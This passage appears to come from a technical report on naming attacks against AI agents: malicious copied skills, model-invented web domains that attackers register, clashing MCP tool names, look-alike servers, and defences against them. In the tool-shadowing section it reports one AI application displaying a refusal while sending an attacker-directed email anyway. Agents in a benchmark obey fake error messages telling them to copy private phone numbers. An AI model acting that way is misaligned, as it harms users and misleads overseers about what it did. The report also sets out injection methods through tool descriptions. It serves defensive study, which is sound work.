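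Later campaigns made more use of existing skills. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported Zenity Labs' findings that attackers copied skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads. That number may include downloads from before the attackers added the code, so it is not a count of victims.

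ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that the company AIR Security reported in November. Since July, an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved versions of popular skills for coding agents, under names that closely resembled the originals. The skills installed a program that steals data from Windows computers.

The attacker's original account is gone, but on 26 November AIR Security still found the malware in 487 public repositories. Of these, 413 were forks, and 20 were genuine developers' repositories that the attacker had altered with a stolen access token. Most of the copies came from people duplicating a repository, as with the `react-codeshift` command that Eriksen traced, so people probably made far fewer separate decisions to trust the misleading name.

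## Invented web addresses

Models invent web addresses in much the same way as package names. If a user asks for the login page of a small bank, the model's training data may include little about that bank but a lot about bank websites. The model then writes an address that follows the usual pattern, such as the bank's name plus "login". If nobody owns the domain, the link fails, but an attacker can buy the domain and receive whatever people or agents send there.

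### Which part of an address an outsider can buy

In the address `help.example.com`, `example.com` is the registrable domain, the part that somebody buys, and `help` is a subdomain. According to *ClaimMirage* (2026), whoever registers a domain can normally create subdomains under it. A model can invent a page, a subdomain or a registrable domain. If it invents a page or subdomain under a company's real domain, usually only that company can create it. The exceptions are sites such as GitHub, where any user can claim an address. If the model invents the registrable domain, anyone can buy it.

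Buying a domain gives an attacker more control than registering a package does, because the buyer controls every address under it. Domains also have no equivalent of PyPI or npm. Many companies sell them under hundreds of endings, such as .com and .org, so a firm that owns its name under one ending may not own it under another. No central body reviews the buyers or their plans. npm can replace a malicious package for everybody at once, but a defender who finds a malicious site has to persuade the company that sold the domain or the one that hosts the site to act.

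The harm depends on what the agent does with the address. If it reads the page, the text enters its prompt and may contain a prompt injection. If it sends data, the domain's owner receives it. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, gives the example of a developer who asks an assistant where an automated build should send its notifications. If the assistant invents the address, the build could send data or secrets to a stranger. If the agent writes the address into code, the program may contact the domain every time it runs, even after the conversation ends.

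Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes this last kind of harm, though in this case an attacker had planted the address. The attacker published a fake programming interface for the Solana blockchain and promoted it with tutorials and dozens of GitHub projects. Code that used the interface sent its transactions to the attacker's wallet. Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the code into their own public projects. Some of those projects showed signs of AI coding tools, which does not prove that a model suggested the address.

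### Login pages for 50 brands

The same Netcraft report, which Security Magazine covered in July 2025, contains an early test of invented addresses. Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, in everyday language, where to log in to 50 brands. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 host names under 97 domains. Of these domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, inactive or parked (owned but without a real site).

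Netcraft's 34% is the share of distinct domains that the brands did not own, so it does not support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on such a site. The share of wrong answers could be much lower, as with the invented skill names that Yuan and colleagues counted. An outsider also could not simply register all 28 domains, since the parked ones already have owners.

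Models got web addresses wrong more often for smaller banks and credit unions than for global brands, which fits the idea that they invent more when their training data contains less about a company. Netcraft sells services that detect and remove phishing sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Unit 42's 2.1 million addresses

In a much larger test, Unit 42 used software to research 913 brands in sectors such as finance, healthcare and government, then write 685,339 prompts about their services. Two models answered the prompts at three temperature settings and produced 2.1 million distinct addresses. Unit 42 does not name the models, but describes them as small, low-cost versions that two companies released in April and June 2025. Larger or newer models, and applications that search the web, may behave differently.

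Threat databases already listed 13,229 of the addresses, or 0.61%, as malicious. About two thirds of these were linked to malware and 16% to phishing. Unit 42 calls these addresses hallucinated, but the models may have learned some of them from their training data. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) found malicious addresses in 4.24% of the code that four models from 2024 wrote in its tests, and traced the problem to scam sites in their training data. Churilov faced a similar ambiguity with package names that had once carried malware.

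Another 809,455 addresses did not work. Unit 42 reduces them to about 250,000 unregistered domains that an attacker could buy, but this number conflicts with its own breakdown:

| What the model invented | Share of addresses that did not work |
|---|---|
| A page on an existing site | 49.7% |
| A subdomain of an existing domain | 39.5% |
| The registrable domain itself | 10.8% |

Only the last group, about 87,630 addresses, has unregistered domains. Each address contains one registrable domain, so if the breakdown is right, at most about 87,630 domains are available to register, roughly a third of the published 250,000. The published figure may include subdomains or domains that already have owners.

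The 87,630 addresses are about 4% of all the addresses the models wrote. Churilov found a rate of 3.6% to 5.0% for package references, but the two results are not comparable because Unit 42 counted each distinct address once, designed its prompts to exploit known model weaknesses, and discarded answers that contained no address.

The second model had fewer broken addresses than the first, 27.5% against 44.6%, but a larger share of its addresses were on unregistered domains that attackers could buy. These made up about 5.5% of all its addresses, against roughly 3% for the first model. A fifth of the second model's failures were unregistered domains, while most of the first model's were missing pages on real sites.

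### Persistence and agreement

Unit 42 ranks invented domains by two measures. The first, which it calls thermal hallucination persistence, is how consistently a model writes the same domain at different temperatures. Many users would probably see a domain that appears even at the lowest temperature, whereas one that appears only at a high temperature may be due to chance.

The second measure is agreement between models, meaning that both write the same nonexistent domain in answer to the same prompt. These domains are comparable to the 104 package names that all of Churilov's models invented.

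Both measures are reasonable ways to decide which names to watch. However, Unit 42 does not report how many domains scored high on either, or whether people were more likely to buy those domains. Also, when two models agree on a name, it is an obvious choice, so a person is more likely to think of it too.

### Domains that attackers registered later

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watch list and checked new registrations against it. It reports that it anticipated attackers' registrations by 18 to 51 days. It describes six cases, none of them with an 18-day gap:

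| Organisation the site imitated | Registration after the models wrote the name | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| Online marketplace of a national postal service | 23 days | Ran a phishing kit that stole payment and identity details |
| National postal service | 51 days | Offered a malicious Android app |
| Sports betting company | 45 days | Copied the site to steal logins from users in Bangladesh |
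| Competing betting company | 40 days | Used the same template, after registering both domains within 18 minutes |
| Regional European bank | 35 days | Not described, but somebody had registered the domain before |
| Large bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before | Stole logins from company administrators |

The marketplace case is Unit 42's main evidence. On 8 March 2026 the two models wrote 13 addresses under one unregistered domain, at all three temperatures. On 31 March an attacker registered the domain and put up a phishing kit called Montana Empire. Files on the attacker's server showed that an AI coding assistant had helped build the kit. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker, like Unit 42's own system, found the domain through a language model's prediction.

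The evidence does not establish this. Unit 42 had logs of the attacker's sessions with the assistant, and says they show the assistant copying the real shop, writing the site's server code and setting up a channel for stolen data. Unit 42 does not mention the assistant suggesting a domain, so the attacker may have chosen the address without its help.

The attacker registered the domain for the bank in the Emirates on 1 April 2025, 11 months before Unit 42's models wrote it, so the attacker cannot have got the name from those answers. A simpler explanation, which Unit 42 itself gives for this kind of case, is that models and attackers "independently converged" on a name. Most of the domains in the table join a brand to a word such as "login", "business" or "app". Attackers were combining brands with ordinary words long before chatbots existed, and a model trained on text containing many web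 addresses would produce the same combinations.

A comparison group could help to separate the two explanations. Unit 42 would need a second list of equally plausible domains that the models had not written, and a count of how many names on each list attackers registered. It reports neither a second list nor the total number of registrations from the first. Because the first list has tens of thousands of plausible names for 913 brands, some would probably match new phishing sites even if no attacker had consulted a model.

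The gap in days also does not show how quickly attackers act on the domains that models invent, because it depends on when Unit 42 first ran its prompts. If Unit 42 had run them a month earlier and got the same domains, every gap would have been a month longer.

The watch list can still be useful if attackers and defenders are just choosing plausible names, because a defender needs only a good list of candidates. A user is also at risk when a model writes an attacker's domain by coincidence. But Unit 42 does not show that any victim reached these sites through a model's answer. It considers autonomous agents the most serious target, yet no agent opened the addresses in its tests, and the attacks it describes were aimed at people. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells the domain filtering that the report recommends.

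### Links from systems that search the web

An application with live search can copy an address from a search result instead of composing one. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly all the links the chatbots cited came from search results, and about 1% to 2% were probably invented. The researchers also gave the same 1,000 prompts to several 2026 models, and the rate of probably invented links ranged from about 0.1% for Grok 4.3 to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

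These rates are weak evidence about invented domains. Amani and colleagues counted a link as invented if the site returned a "page not found" error and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. An unregistered domain has no site to return that error. The study put failed connections in an "unknown" category along with sites that block automated visits, and this category held roughly 7% to 12% of the links. Some links in the invented category may be real pages that disappeared before the archive saved them. For ChatGPT, the "invented" share was higher among links from search results (2.0%) than among links the model supplied itself (0.97%).

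In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) included links that failed to connect. They tested ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that 3.0% to 13.3% of cited links had probably never existed, depending on the system. The highest rate came from a Google agent that writes long research reports. Rao and colleagues suspect that such agents blend patterns from several pages into a new address, though the rate for OpenAI's equivalent was 3.5%. Most of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and the study does not separate unregistered domains from missing pages on real sites.

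Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool for checking their own links. The share of broken links fell from 4.9–16.0% to under 1%, although the detailed results still list 0.4% to 1.8% of links as probably invented. The tool labels a failed connection "unknown", so it does not distinguish unregistered domains from other failed connections. If an attacker has bought the domain, the tool reports the link as working.

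A search tool that fails can also lead a model to invent more web addresses. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, asked four models to list exactly 50 domains for each of 36 brands that phishers often imitate. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered from memory, 74% of the domains it listed were genuine. With a search tool that timed out for most brands, the share fell to 4.7%, because the model filled its lists with plausible domains that did not exist. Asking for exactly 50 domains encourages invention, especially for brands with few sites.

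Some applications restrict which addresses an agent may open. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* opens only addresses that came from the user or from earlier search and fetch results, so Claude cannot use it to open an address it composed itself. OpenAI lets agents open an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already seen it. Both companies designed these rules to stop agents leaking private data inside an address, but the rules also block most invented addresses. The rules do not cover addresses that the agent writes into a program.

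Copying a link from a search result is not always safe either. When Netcraft asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link led to a phishing page. The model had not invented that address, and the bank's real site appeared further down.

### What reputation and age reveal about a domain

Security software often blocks domains on lists of known malicious sites, or gives each domain a reputation score based on its past behaviour. Neither method has data on a new domain. Unit 42 saw attackers put harmful content online within hours of registration, and in the marketplace case the phishing kit was ready before the attacker bought the domain. Some attackers avoid detection for longer by showing harmless pages to automated scanners and the real page only to people.

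Unlike a blocklist, an age check works on a site's first day. Public registration records, available through a service called WHOIS, usually give a domain's registration date. A tool that refused domains less than a month old would have stopped visits to both postal sites when they opened. It would also block the sites of honest new businesses and new product sites from established companies. An attacker could get past it by buying a domain and waiting.

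Old domains are not necessarily safe. Mashood and Nabeel cite earlier research showing that nearly 60% of abusive domains that combine a brand with another word last more than 1,000 days. The fake site for the bank in the Emirates had been running for almost a year when Unit 42's models produced its address. A domain's age also doesn't show whether a page on a shared host is safe. The false Wells Fargo page was on Google Sites, so a domain check would have found `google.com`, which is long established.

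Who owns a domain is a better test than how old it is, but a model cannot tell the owner from the name. Companies buy domains that resemble their own to keep them from attackers, and others for new products, so a suspicious-looking domain may be genuine. When Mashood and Nabeel asked models whether a domain belonged to a brand, the models recognised only 8% to 26% of the brand's own domains from memory. With access to registration records, they recognised 67% to 80% and almost never accepted an outsider's domain as the brand's. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had used the same kind of records to decide which domains each brand owned. Many owners also hide their identity in the records.

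*ClaimMirage* found that an attacker can change a model's judgement of whether a domain is a threat by writing claims into the domain name.

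## Clashing tool and server names

When two MCP servers connected to the same agent application offer tools with the same name, the application must resolve the clash, because there is no public registry to do so. Applications handle this differently.

### How a tool call reaches a server

Users usually list their servers in a configuration file. Each entry has a short name and either a command that starts the server on the user's machine or the web address of a remote service. The application connects separately to each server and requests its list of tools. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes how the application then merges these lists into the single list that it sends to the model.

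In the protocol's example, the tool `get_weather` has a one-sentence description and requires one text input, the location. The server writes the whole entry, and the model chooses between tools by reading their entries.

When the model requests a tool, the application looks up the name, finds the connection it belongs to and sends the call. The call contains the tool's name and inputs but does not need to identify the server, because the connection already determines it. An ambiguous name therefore causes trouble inside the application, between the model's reply and the outgoing call.

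A server may also change its list of tools later. Under the Model Context Protocol, it can notify the application, which then requests the new list. The names of two tools can therefore start to clash long after the user reviewed them.

### Two tools called `send_email`

Suppose a user has connected `<work-mail>`, which handles company email, and `<notes-helper>`, a note-taking server written by a stranger. Both offer a tool called `send_email`, and the user asks the agent to send a contract to a client.

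If the application passes both names on unchanged, the request will probably fail. Microsoft's *Tool-space Interference* explains that model providers reject a request whose tool list contains the same name twice. The code editor Zed had this problem, which Fenner describes in *agent*, a note on the code change that fixed it. A hostile server could use such a clash to stop an agent from working, but the contract would not leave the company.

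The result could be worse if the application keeps only one entry for each name. One of the two tools then disappears from the list without any error, and the remaining `send_email` may belong to `<notes-helper>`. In that case, the stranger would receive the client's address and the contract. The server could forward the message or report success without sending it, and the user might not notice.

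If two servers register the same name and the application keeps the last one registered, a newly connected server can displace one that the user has relied on for months. If it keeps the first, the older server is safe from this as long as the application lists new servers after old ones.

Li and Gao found a related fault in Cursor in 2025. They tested four applications with two connected servers that both offered `send_email`, repeating each experiment five times with each model. Cursor put the server's name in front of each tool name, so the model could choose the right one. But Cursor ignored the prefix when it made the call and always ran whichever of the two tools came first in its list. A record of the model's replies would have shown the right server even when the call went to the wrong one.

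Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline did not have this fault. Li and Gao reported it to Cursor but had received no answer when they wrote the paper. Later versions may behave differently.

### Naming rules in the protocol

The July 2026 specification recommends that names have 1 to 128 characters and use only unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. Servers that follow this recommendation cannot use look-alike letters from other alphabets, a trick that Neupane and colleagues catalogue. But names are case-sensitive, so `send_email` and `Send_Email` count as different tools.

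The November version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification did not address name clashes between servers. The July version added advice to distinguish tools whose names clash, but this is a recommendation, so an application can ignore it and still follow the protocol.

The protocol also has no formal namespaces for tools. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, which predates the July specification, urged the protocol's designers to add them. Registries can ask publishers to prove they own a namespace, but that controls who may list a server, not which tool an application runs.

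### How applications keep tools apart

Most applications with published documentation add a prefix to tool names. According to Anthropic, the model in Claude Code sees names of the form `mcp__<server>__<tool>`. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, uses `mcp_<server>_<tool>` and records which server each full name belongs to. OpenAI's Codex has registered all MCP tools in one format since April 2026, according to Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026). Before that, it used one format for tools it loaded immediately and another for tools loaded later.

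Libraries for building agents leave more to the developer. Microsoft reports that OpenAI's Agents SDK stops with an error when two servers offer the same tool name. Agno introduced an optional tool-name prefix in November 2025 and recommends it for connecting several servers (Agno's *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025)).

Claude Code and Gemini CLI take the tool prefix from the user's configuration, which is safer than using the name the server reports. But users often copy that configuration, including the name, from the server's setup instructions, so the publisher often chooses the prefix. If the instructions name the server `<work-mail>`, all its tools will have that prefix unless the user changes it, no matter who runs the server.

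Two servers can also have the same name. In Gemini CLI, if both offer the same tool, the tool registered last overwrites the earlier one. Claude Code warns the user when different settings files define the same server name with different addresses. It also reserves the names of its built-in servers and skips any other server that uses one.

Joining server and tool names with a character that is common in those names creates a further ambiguity. With a single underscore as the separator, a server called `mail` with a tool called `work_send` produces `mcp_mail_work_send`, and so does a server called `mail_work` with a tool called `send`. Claude Code separates names with a double underscore, which makes this overlap less likely.

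Permissions depend on these names too. A Claude Code user can approve every tool from a server with one rule based on the server's prefix, and Gemini CLI keeps lists of trusted servers and tools by name. An approval tied only to a name would also cover a different server that later took the same name.

A person asked to approve a tool call may be given less information about the tool's source than the model is. Zed now sends the model prefixed names but still shows users the plain name from the server, so two `send_email` tools look the same to the user unless something else on the screen identifies the server.

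### How often tool names clash

Microsoft researchers started servers from two registries, Smithery and Docker MCP Hub, and examined the 1,470 that worked and were not duplicates. They found name collisions between 775 tools. If 775 is the number of individual tools, about 6% of the servers' 12,643 tools shared a name with a tool on another server.

The most common clashing name was `search`, which 32 servers offered. Nine servers offered `send_message` and eight offered `execute_command`, and a call to either of these could do more damage if it reached the wrong server.

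Li and Gao extracted 44,499 tools from Python servers. The most common name, `add`, appeared 379 times. It probably comes from example code, which often demonstrates a tool by adding two numbers, so raw counts exaggerate how often clashes matter.

Neither study measured how many users have connected two servers whose tools clash. A tool name that appears on 32 servers in a catalogue is harmless to someone who uses only one of those servers.

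Microsoft also lists about 20 names for web search, including `websearch`, `web_search` and `search_web`. Because the names all differ, an application can route every call correctly even when the model picks a tool the user did not intend.

### Look-alike names and persuasive descriptions

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose between similar tools. The benchmark gave ten models 65 everyday tasks, such as finding national parks with hiking trails, and real tools from popular MCP servers. It also included hostile versions of these tools for 12 types of attack, with 2,000 test cases in all.

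In the name-collision test, the agent had both the genuine tool and a copy with `_v1` added to its name. If the agent called the copy, it received a fake error message with instructions to do something harmful first, such as copying a phone number from a private file. A second test used the same fake error, but the copy's description began with "This is the best tool in the world". In a third, the agent had only the hostile tool.

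The attack counted as successful only if the harm occurred, so an agent failed the name-collision test only if it picked the copy and then obeyed the error message. The average success rate of 14.6% therefore does not measure how often models picked the wrong tool.

The benchmark also records how often the agent called the genuine tool that the task required:

| Model | Harm, `_v1` copy | Harm, persuasive copy | Harm, hostile tool only | Called genuine tool, `_v1` copy | Called genuine tool, persuasive copy |
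|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35.0% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.5% | 8.8% | 17.1% | 13.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.3% | 18.8% | 27.2% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.0% | 11.3% | 19.0% | 31.3% | 38.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.0% | 35.0% | 65.9% | 90.0% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0% | 50.0% | 64.9% | 80.0% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.8% | 55.0% | 85.3% | 93.8% | 80.0% |
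| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 20.0% | 19.0% | 41.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.3% | 41.3% | 25.9% | 27.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Average | 14.6% | 30.4% | 39.2% | 57.0% | 40.6% |

GPT-5 had a 0% harm rate in the name-collision test, but this is weak evidence that it can tell two similar names apart, because it almost never obeyed the fake error even when it had no other tool. It called the genuine tool in 90% of cases, which is better evidence, although it may have tried the copy first in some of them.

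The persuasive description caused about twice as much harm on average as the similar name. Seven of the ten models called the genuine tool less often when they faced the persuasive description, while the three Llama models called it more often. Weaker models also failed many tasks without calling any suitable tool, so the share of runs without a genuine call does not measure how often models chose the wrong tool.

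A user can get the right result and still be harmed. DeepSeek-V3.1 obeyed the persuasive copy in 55% of cases and called the genuine tool in 80%, so it must have done both in at least 35%. In those cases it probably called the copy first, obeyed its fake error, and then finished the task with the genuine tool.

Every model in the test dates from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark also doesn't test tools with identical names, which the application handles by its own rule.

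### When a description redirects another tool

A persuasive tool description takes effect earlier than a clashing name, by changing which tool the model chooses. Prefixes on tool names do not help, because the model calls the attacker's tool by its correct full name and the application delivers the call to it.

A hostile tool description can do harm even if the model never calls that tool. The application puts every description into the same prompt, so text from one server can influence how the model uses another server's tools. In an attack that Li and Gao call tool shadowing, the attacker's tool description misleads the model about whom to email. The model then calls the genuine `send_email` tool on the correct server, but with the attacker's address as the recipient.

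The attack worked in every trial on Cursor and Cline and in all but one on Windsurf. Claude Desktop sometimes refused, though in two cases it displayed a refusal and sent the email anyway. All the applications except Cline hid the details of each call by default, so the user saw only a summary that the email had been sent. The protocol recommends showing users the inputs before a call, which would have revealed the address. Signed tool definitions could show who wrote a description and whether it had changed, but a signed description can still be misleading.

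### Calls to tools that do not exist

Models sometimes call a tool that no connected server offers. This is much less dangerous than inventing a package name, because an outsider cannot register the missing tool. The application looks up tool names in its own list and has nowhere to send a call if the name is not there.

The protocol defines an "unknown tool" error for servers that receive such a call. Claude Code holds a call to a tool from an earlier conversation for up to ten seconds if the tool's server is still making its first connection. If the server does not connect by then, the call fails with "No such tool available", according to Anthropic.

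Li and Gao removed a server and then continued a conversation in which the agent had used one of its tools. The tool was gone from the current list, but it still appeared in the conversation, and the model sometimes called it again. None of the four applications checked whether the tool still existed before trying to run it. Cline's models called the missing tool every time, while Windsurf's did so least often.

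These calls will usually fail. But if the user has since connected another server with the same name that offers the same tool, calls from the old conversation could go to the new server.

### Look-alike servers

All of these attacks need a hostile server on the user's list, and a misleading server name is one way to get it there. Voice assistants had a similar problem. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2018), Kumar and colleagues showed that Alexa consistently misheard certain words. An attacker could publish a skill (Amazon's term for a voice app) under the misheard name and receive requests meant for another app. *Dangerous Skills* (2018) added a variant in which the attacker's app uses the real app's name plus a word such as "please", which polite users say anyway.

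MCP servers are vulnerable to the same trick, with extra words added to a product's name. Developers mark a package as an MCP server by adding something like `-mcp`, `-mcp-server` or `mcp-` to the name, and nobody enforces one form, so a user who wants the server for `<product>` has to guess which package is genuine.

Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. On npm they found 408 groups of servers whose names differed only in such additions. In 80.6% of these groups, the packages had different maintainers. An impostor could therefore blend in easily, but the figure is not a count of impostors, since several developers may legitimately write servers for the same product.

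Many configurations launch a local server with the `npx` command, so a server with a look-alike name can run code on the user's machine before the model calls any of its tools.

Four of the six registries are only indexes that link to servers hosted elsewhere, and 99.16% of their links lead to GitHub. Li and Gao counted 1,379 dead links in these four registries, of which 212 pointed to GitHub accounts that anyone could register. Another 304 links still worked only because GitHub redirected them from old account names that anyone could claim. A server listed in two of the registries may be counted twice in these totals.

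In 139 of the redirected cases, the developer had relisted the server under the new account. The registry then showed two entries with the same name, and a stranger could take over the older one.

An attacker may not need a similar name if they can alter the genuine server. The registry mcp.so publishes sample configurations that developers submit, and nine of them contained GitHub access tokens. Five of the tokens still worked in July 2025. Depending on its permissions, such a token could let an attacker make changes to the server.

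Li and Gao found few signs that anyone was exploiting these weaknesses. Among the 44,499 tools they extracted, they identified 14 with malicious instructions in the description, and most of those looked like demonstrations. Their search covered only Python servers and looked mainly for descriptions with a section marked "IMPORTANT". It would therefore have missed a server that copied a well-known name and behaved normally until someone trusted it with data.

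## Checks by the model and the agent

Before installing a package, an agent can ask the registry whether the name exists. The registry gives one of two answers, but three kinds of name can appear in an install command:

| Name in the install command | Registry's answer | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| `<real-package>`, which the user needs | Exists | Installation goes ahead |
| `<invented-name>`, which nobody has registered | Does not exist | Installation stops |
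| `<invented-name>`, after an attacker has registered it | Exists | Installation goes ahead and fetches the attacker's package |

Checking whether a package name exists stops installations that would have failed anyway but lets through a malicious package registered under that name, so a defence must check more than existence. The existence check still helps before an attacker registers the name, because a name that the agent drops immediately does not get into project files. `react-codeshift` had been in copied skills for three months when Eriksen registered it.

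### Whether models recognise their own inventions

A model can also check a name from memory. Registering a package does not change a trained model's memory, so this check could in principle catch a name that an attacker has registered. Two studies tested models with yes-or-no questions and reached opposite conclusions.

Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mix of real and invented Python package names and asked whether each was valid. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had invented themselves. CodeLlama did worse because it called most names valid.

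Yuan and colleagues asked seven models whether skills existed. The models said no to about nine names in ten, rejecting 91% of the names they had invented but recognising only 10% of the real ones they had recommended. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on real and invented names, was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most of the difference probably comes from what the models were asked about. Models have seen popular Python packages many times in training, but most of the models in the skills study finished training before the skill format existed, so they had little reason to say yes when asked about a skill.

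Yuan and colleagues offer another explanation, that a model reviews a name with the same biases that led it to generate the name. Their evidence is that models judged 46.6% of other models' names correctly but only 32.2% of their own. However, a model that labels nearly every name as invented scores higher when more of the names are invented. The reported rates imply that about 42% of the names from other models were invented, compared with about 27% of the models' own. On balanced accuracy, which gives real and invented names equal weight, the gap shrinks to 53% for other models' names and 51% for their own.

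Even the models with better results would raise many false alarms. Suppose a model correctly judges whether a package is real for 89% of names, roughly what GPT-4 Turbo achieved on its own output, and 4 of every 100 packages it names are invented. It would flag three or four of the invented packages and ten or eleven of the 96 real ones, so most of its warnings would be wrong.

### Giving the model real names

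Spracklen and colleagues tried three ways to reduce inventions in DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B:

- **Retrieval** adds relevant information to the prompt. The researchers built a database of the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages and the questions each could help answer, and gave the model the five entries closest to its task.
- **Self-refinement** asks the model whether the packages it named are valid. If it says no, it has to answer again without them, up to five times.
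- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further. The researchers used 560,000 answers from their main experiment, after removing the invented names.

| Method | Invented packages, CodeLlama | Invented packages, DeepSeek Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.28% | 16.14% |
| Retrieval | 13.40% | 12.24% |
| Self-refinement | 25.51% | 13.04% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.27% | 2.66% |
| All three | 9.32% | 2.40% |

Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama, which tends to accept any name. Fine-tuning brought DeepSeek Coder's rate of invented package names below that of every OpenAI model in the study, but its score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's score fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. Spracklen and colleagues call the new scores comparable to those of other well-known models, such as Mistral 7B, but DeepSeek Coder lost about half of its correct solutions. The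 researchers did not measure code quality for retrieval or self-refinement, which leave the model unchanged.

Fine-tuning of this kind also uses the registry to determine which names are correct. If an attacker had registered an invented name before the researchers compiled their list, the name would have stayed in the training data as a correct answer. Unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular outputs, would have the same weakness if the registry determined which names to remove, because an attacker could protect a name by registering it first.

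The retrieval database is harder to corrupt, because a newly registered package would not be among the 20,000 most popular. But it does not help with legitimate packages outside that group.

For skills, Yuan and colleagues built a similar index of real names and descriptions. For each of 2,000 prompts, they gave the model the ten closest skills and told it to recommend nothing else. Invented names almost disappeared:

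| Model | Invented share, no retrieval | Invented share, retrieval | Named the right skill, no retrieval | Named the right skill, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Average | 40.8% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 13.6% |

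In tests by Yuan and colleagues, retrieval made the two stronger models less useful but the two weaker ones much more useful, and average usefulness rose. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that retrieval crippled the agents' usefulness, which it bases on none of them naming the right skill more than 16% of the time. The models were poor at finding the right skill with or without this defence.

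Self-refinement did worse here too. It lowered the average invented share from 40.8% to 33.2%, mainly because the share of prompts with no recommendation rose from 73.9% to 87.4%. Ministral-3 gave no recommendation on 99.3% of prompts, while its invented share rose.

Whether an index of skills can be trusted also depends on who can publish in it. If the index covers an open registry, an attacker can publish a skill there, and its name becomes one of the "real" names the model may recommend.

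### Agreement between models

Different models often invent different names, so a system could accept a name only if several models suggest it. Yuan and colleagues required two of their 12 systems to agree on a skill, which removed 92.8% of the invented names and kept 44.8% of the real ones. Requiring three systems to agree removed over 98% of the invented names but kept only 21.9% of the real ones.

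These percentages count each name once. Names that more than one system invented came up more often than the rest and made up 15.3% of the invented recommendations. Requiring two systems to agree would therefore stop about 85% of them. Some of the 12 systems also ran the same model, so their votes were not independent. The figures also depend on the study's total of 5,669 invented names, which conflicts with its table.

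The method looks weaker for packages, because all five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names. These names made up 42% of the invented references and would pass even a unanimous vote.

Raj and Sahu saw something similar with their backup model, which produced an answer without flagged names in only 14 of the 85 cases passed to it. The two models often invented the same names. Raj and Sahu recommend a backup from a different model family but did not test one.

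### Searching before fetching

A web search gives the agent information that its model lacks. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* reports on 1,381 repository addresses that Cursor's command-line agent produced for five recent projects, with three models and different wordings of the request. When the agent searched the web first, 877 of 939 addresses were correct (93.4%). Without a search, 4 of 442 were correct (0.9%).

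The agent decided when to search, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the gap is very large, and other tests show a similar pattern. In separate runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was never wrong when it searched and always wrong when it did not. In Gemini CLI, all 53 correct addresses came from the 74 runs where the agent searched.

The weakness is that agents often skip the search. Cursor's agent skipped it in 32% of the runs that produced an address. The wording of the request greatly affected how often models searched. With one wording, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21%. With another, Gemini searched in 2% and Sonnet in 49%. Users have no way of knowing which wording will make a given model search.

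The researchers therefore suggest building the search into the application. The application could block the tool that fetches a repository until the agent has searched, so the model would no longer decide whether to search. They also suggest giving the model examples of plans in which the agent searches first. They did not test either measure.

Software makers reacted differently to the findings. Google passed the report to a product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings or guardrails. ClawHub said it was considering changes that would make the agent search for a skill and check its details before installing it. Cursor and GitHub said the problem was outside the scope of their bug bounty programmes. OpenClaw closed the report because its security policy treats a skill as trusted once a trusted user has installed it.

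Searching does not always lead the agent to the right address. One of the five projects shared its name with something else, and the agent got its address wrong in about half the runs, even with a wording that worked well for most other projects. Search results can also include an attacker's page, as when Perplexity put a fake Wells Fargo page at the top.

Search helps with repositories because it tends to turn up the project's address, including the owner's name, which the agent needs. For the invented skill names that Yuan and colleagues collected, search showed only that a phrase had a meaning, not that anyone had published a skill under that name.

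Yuan and colleagues recommend that an agent look up skills in an authenticated index and refuse any name that does not lead to an actual skill file. This would fix the search problem, but whether it would stop an attacker's skill depends on who can add entries to the index.

### Reasoning agents and live lookups

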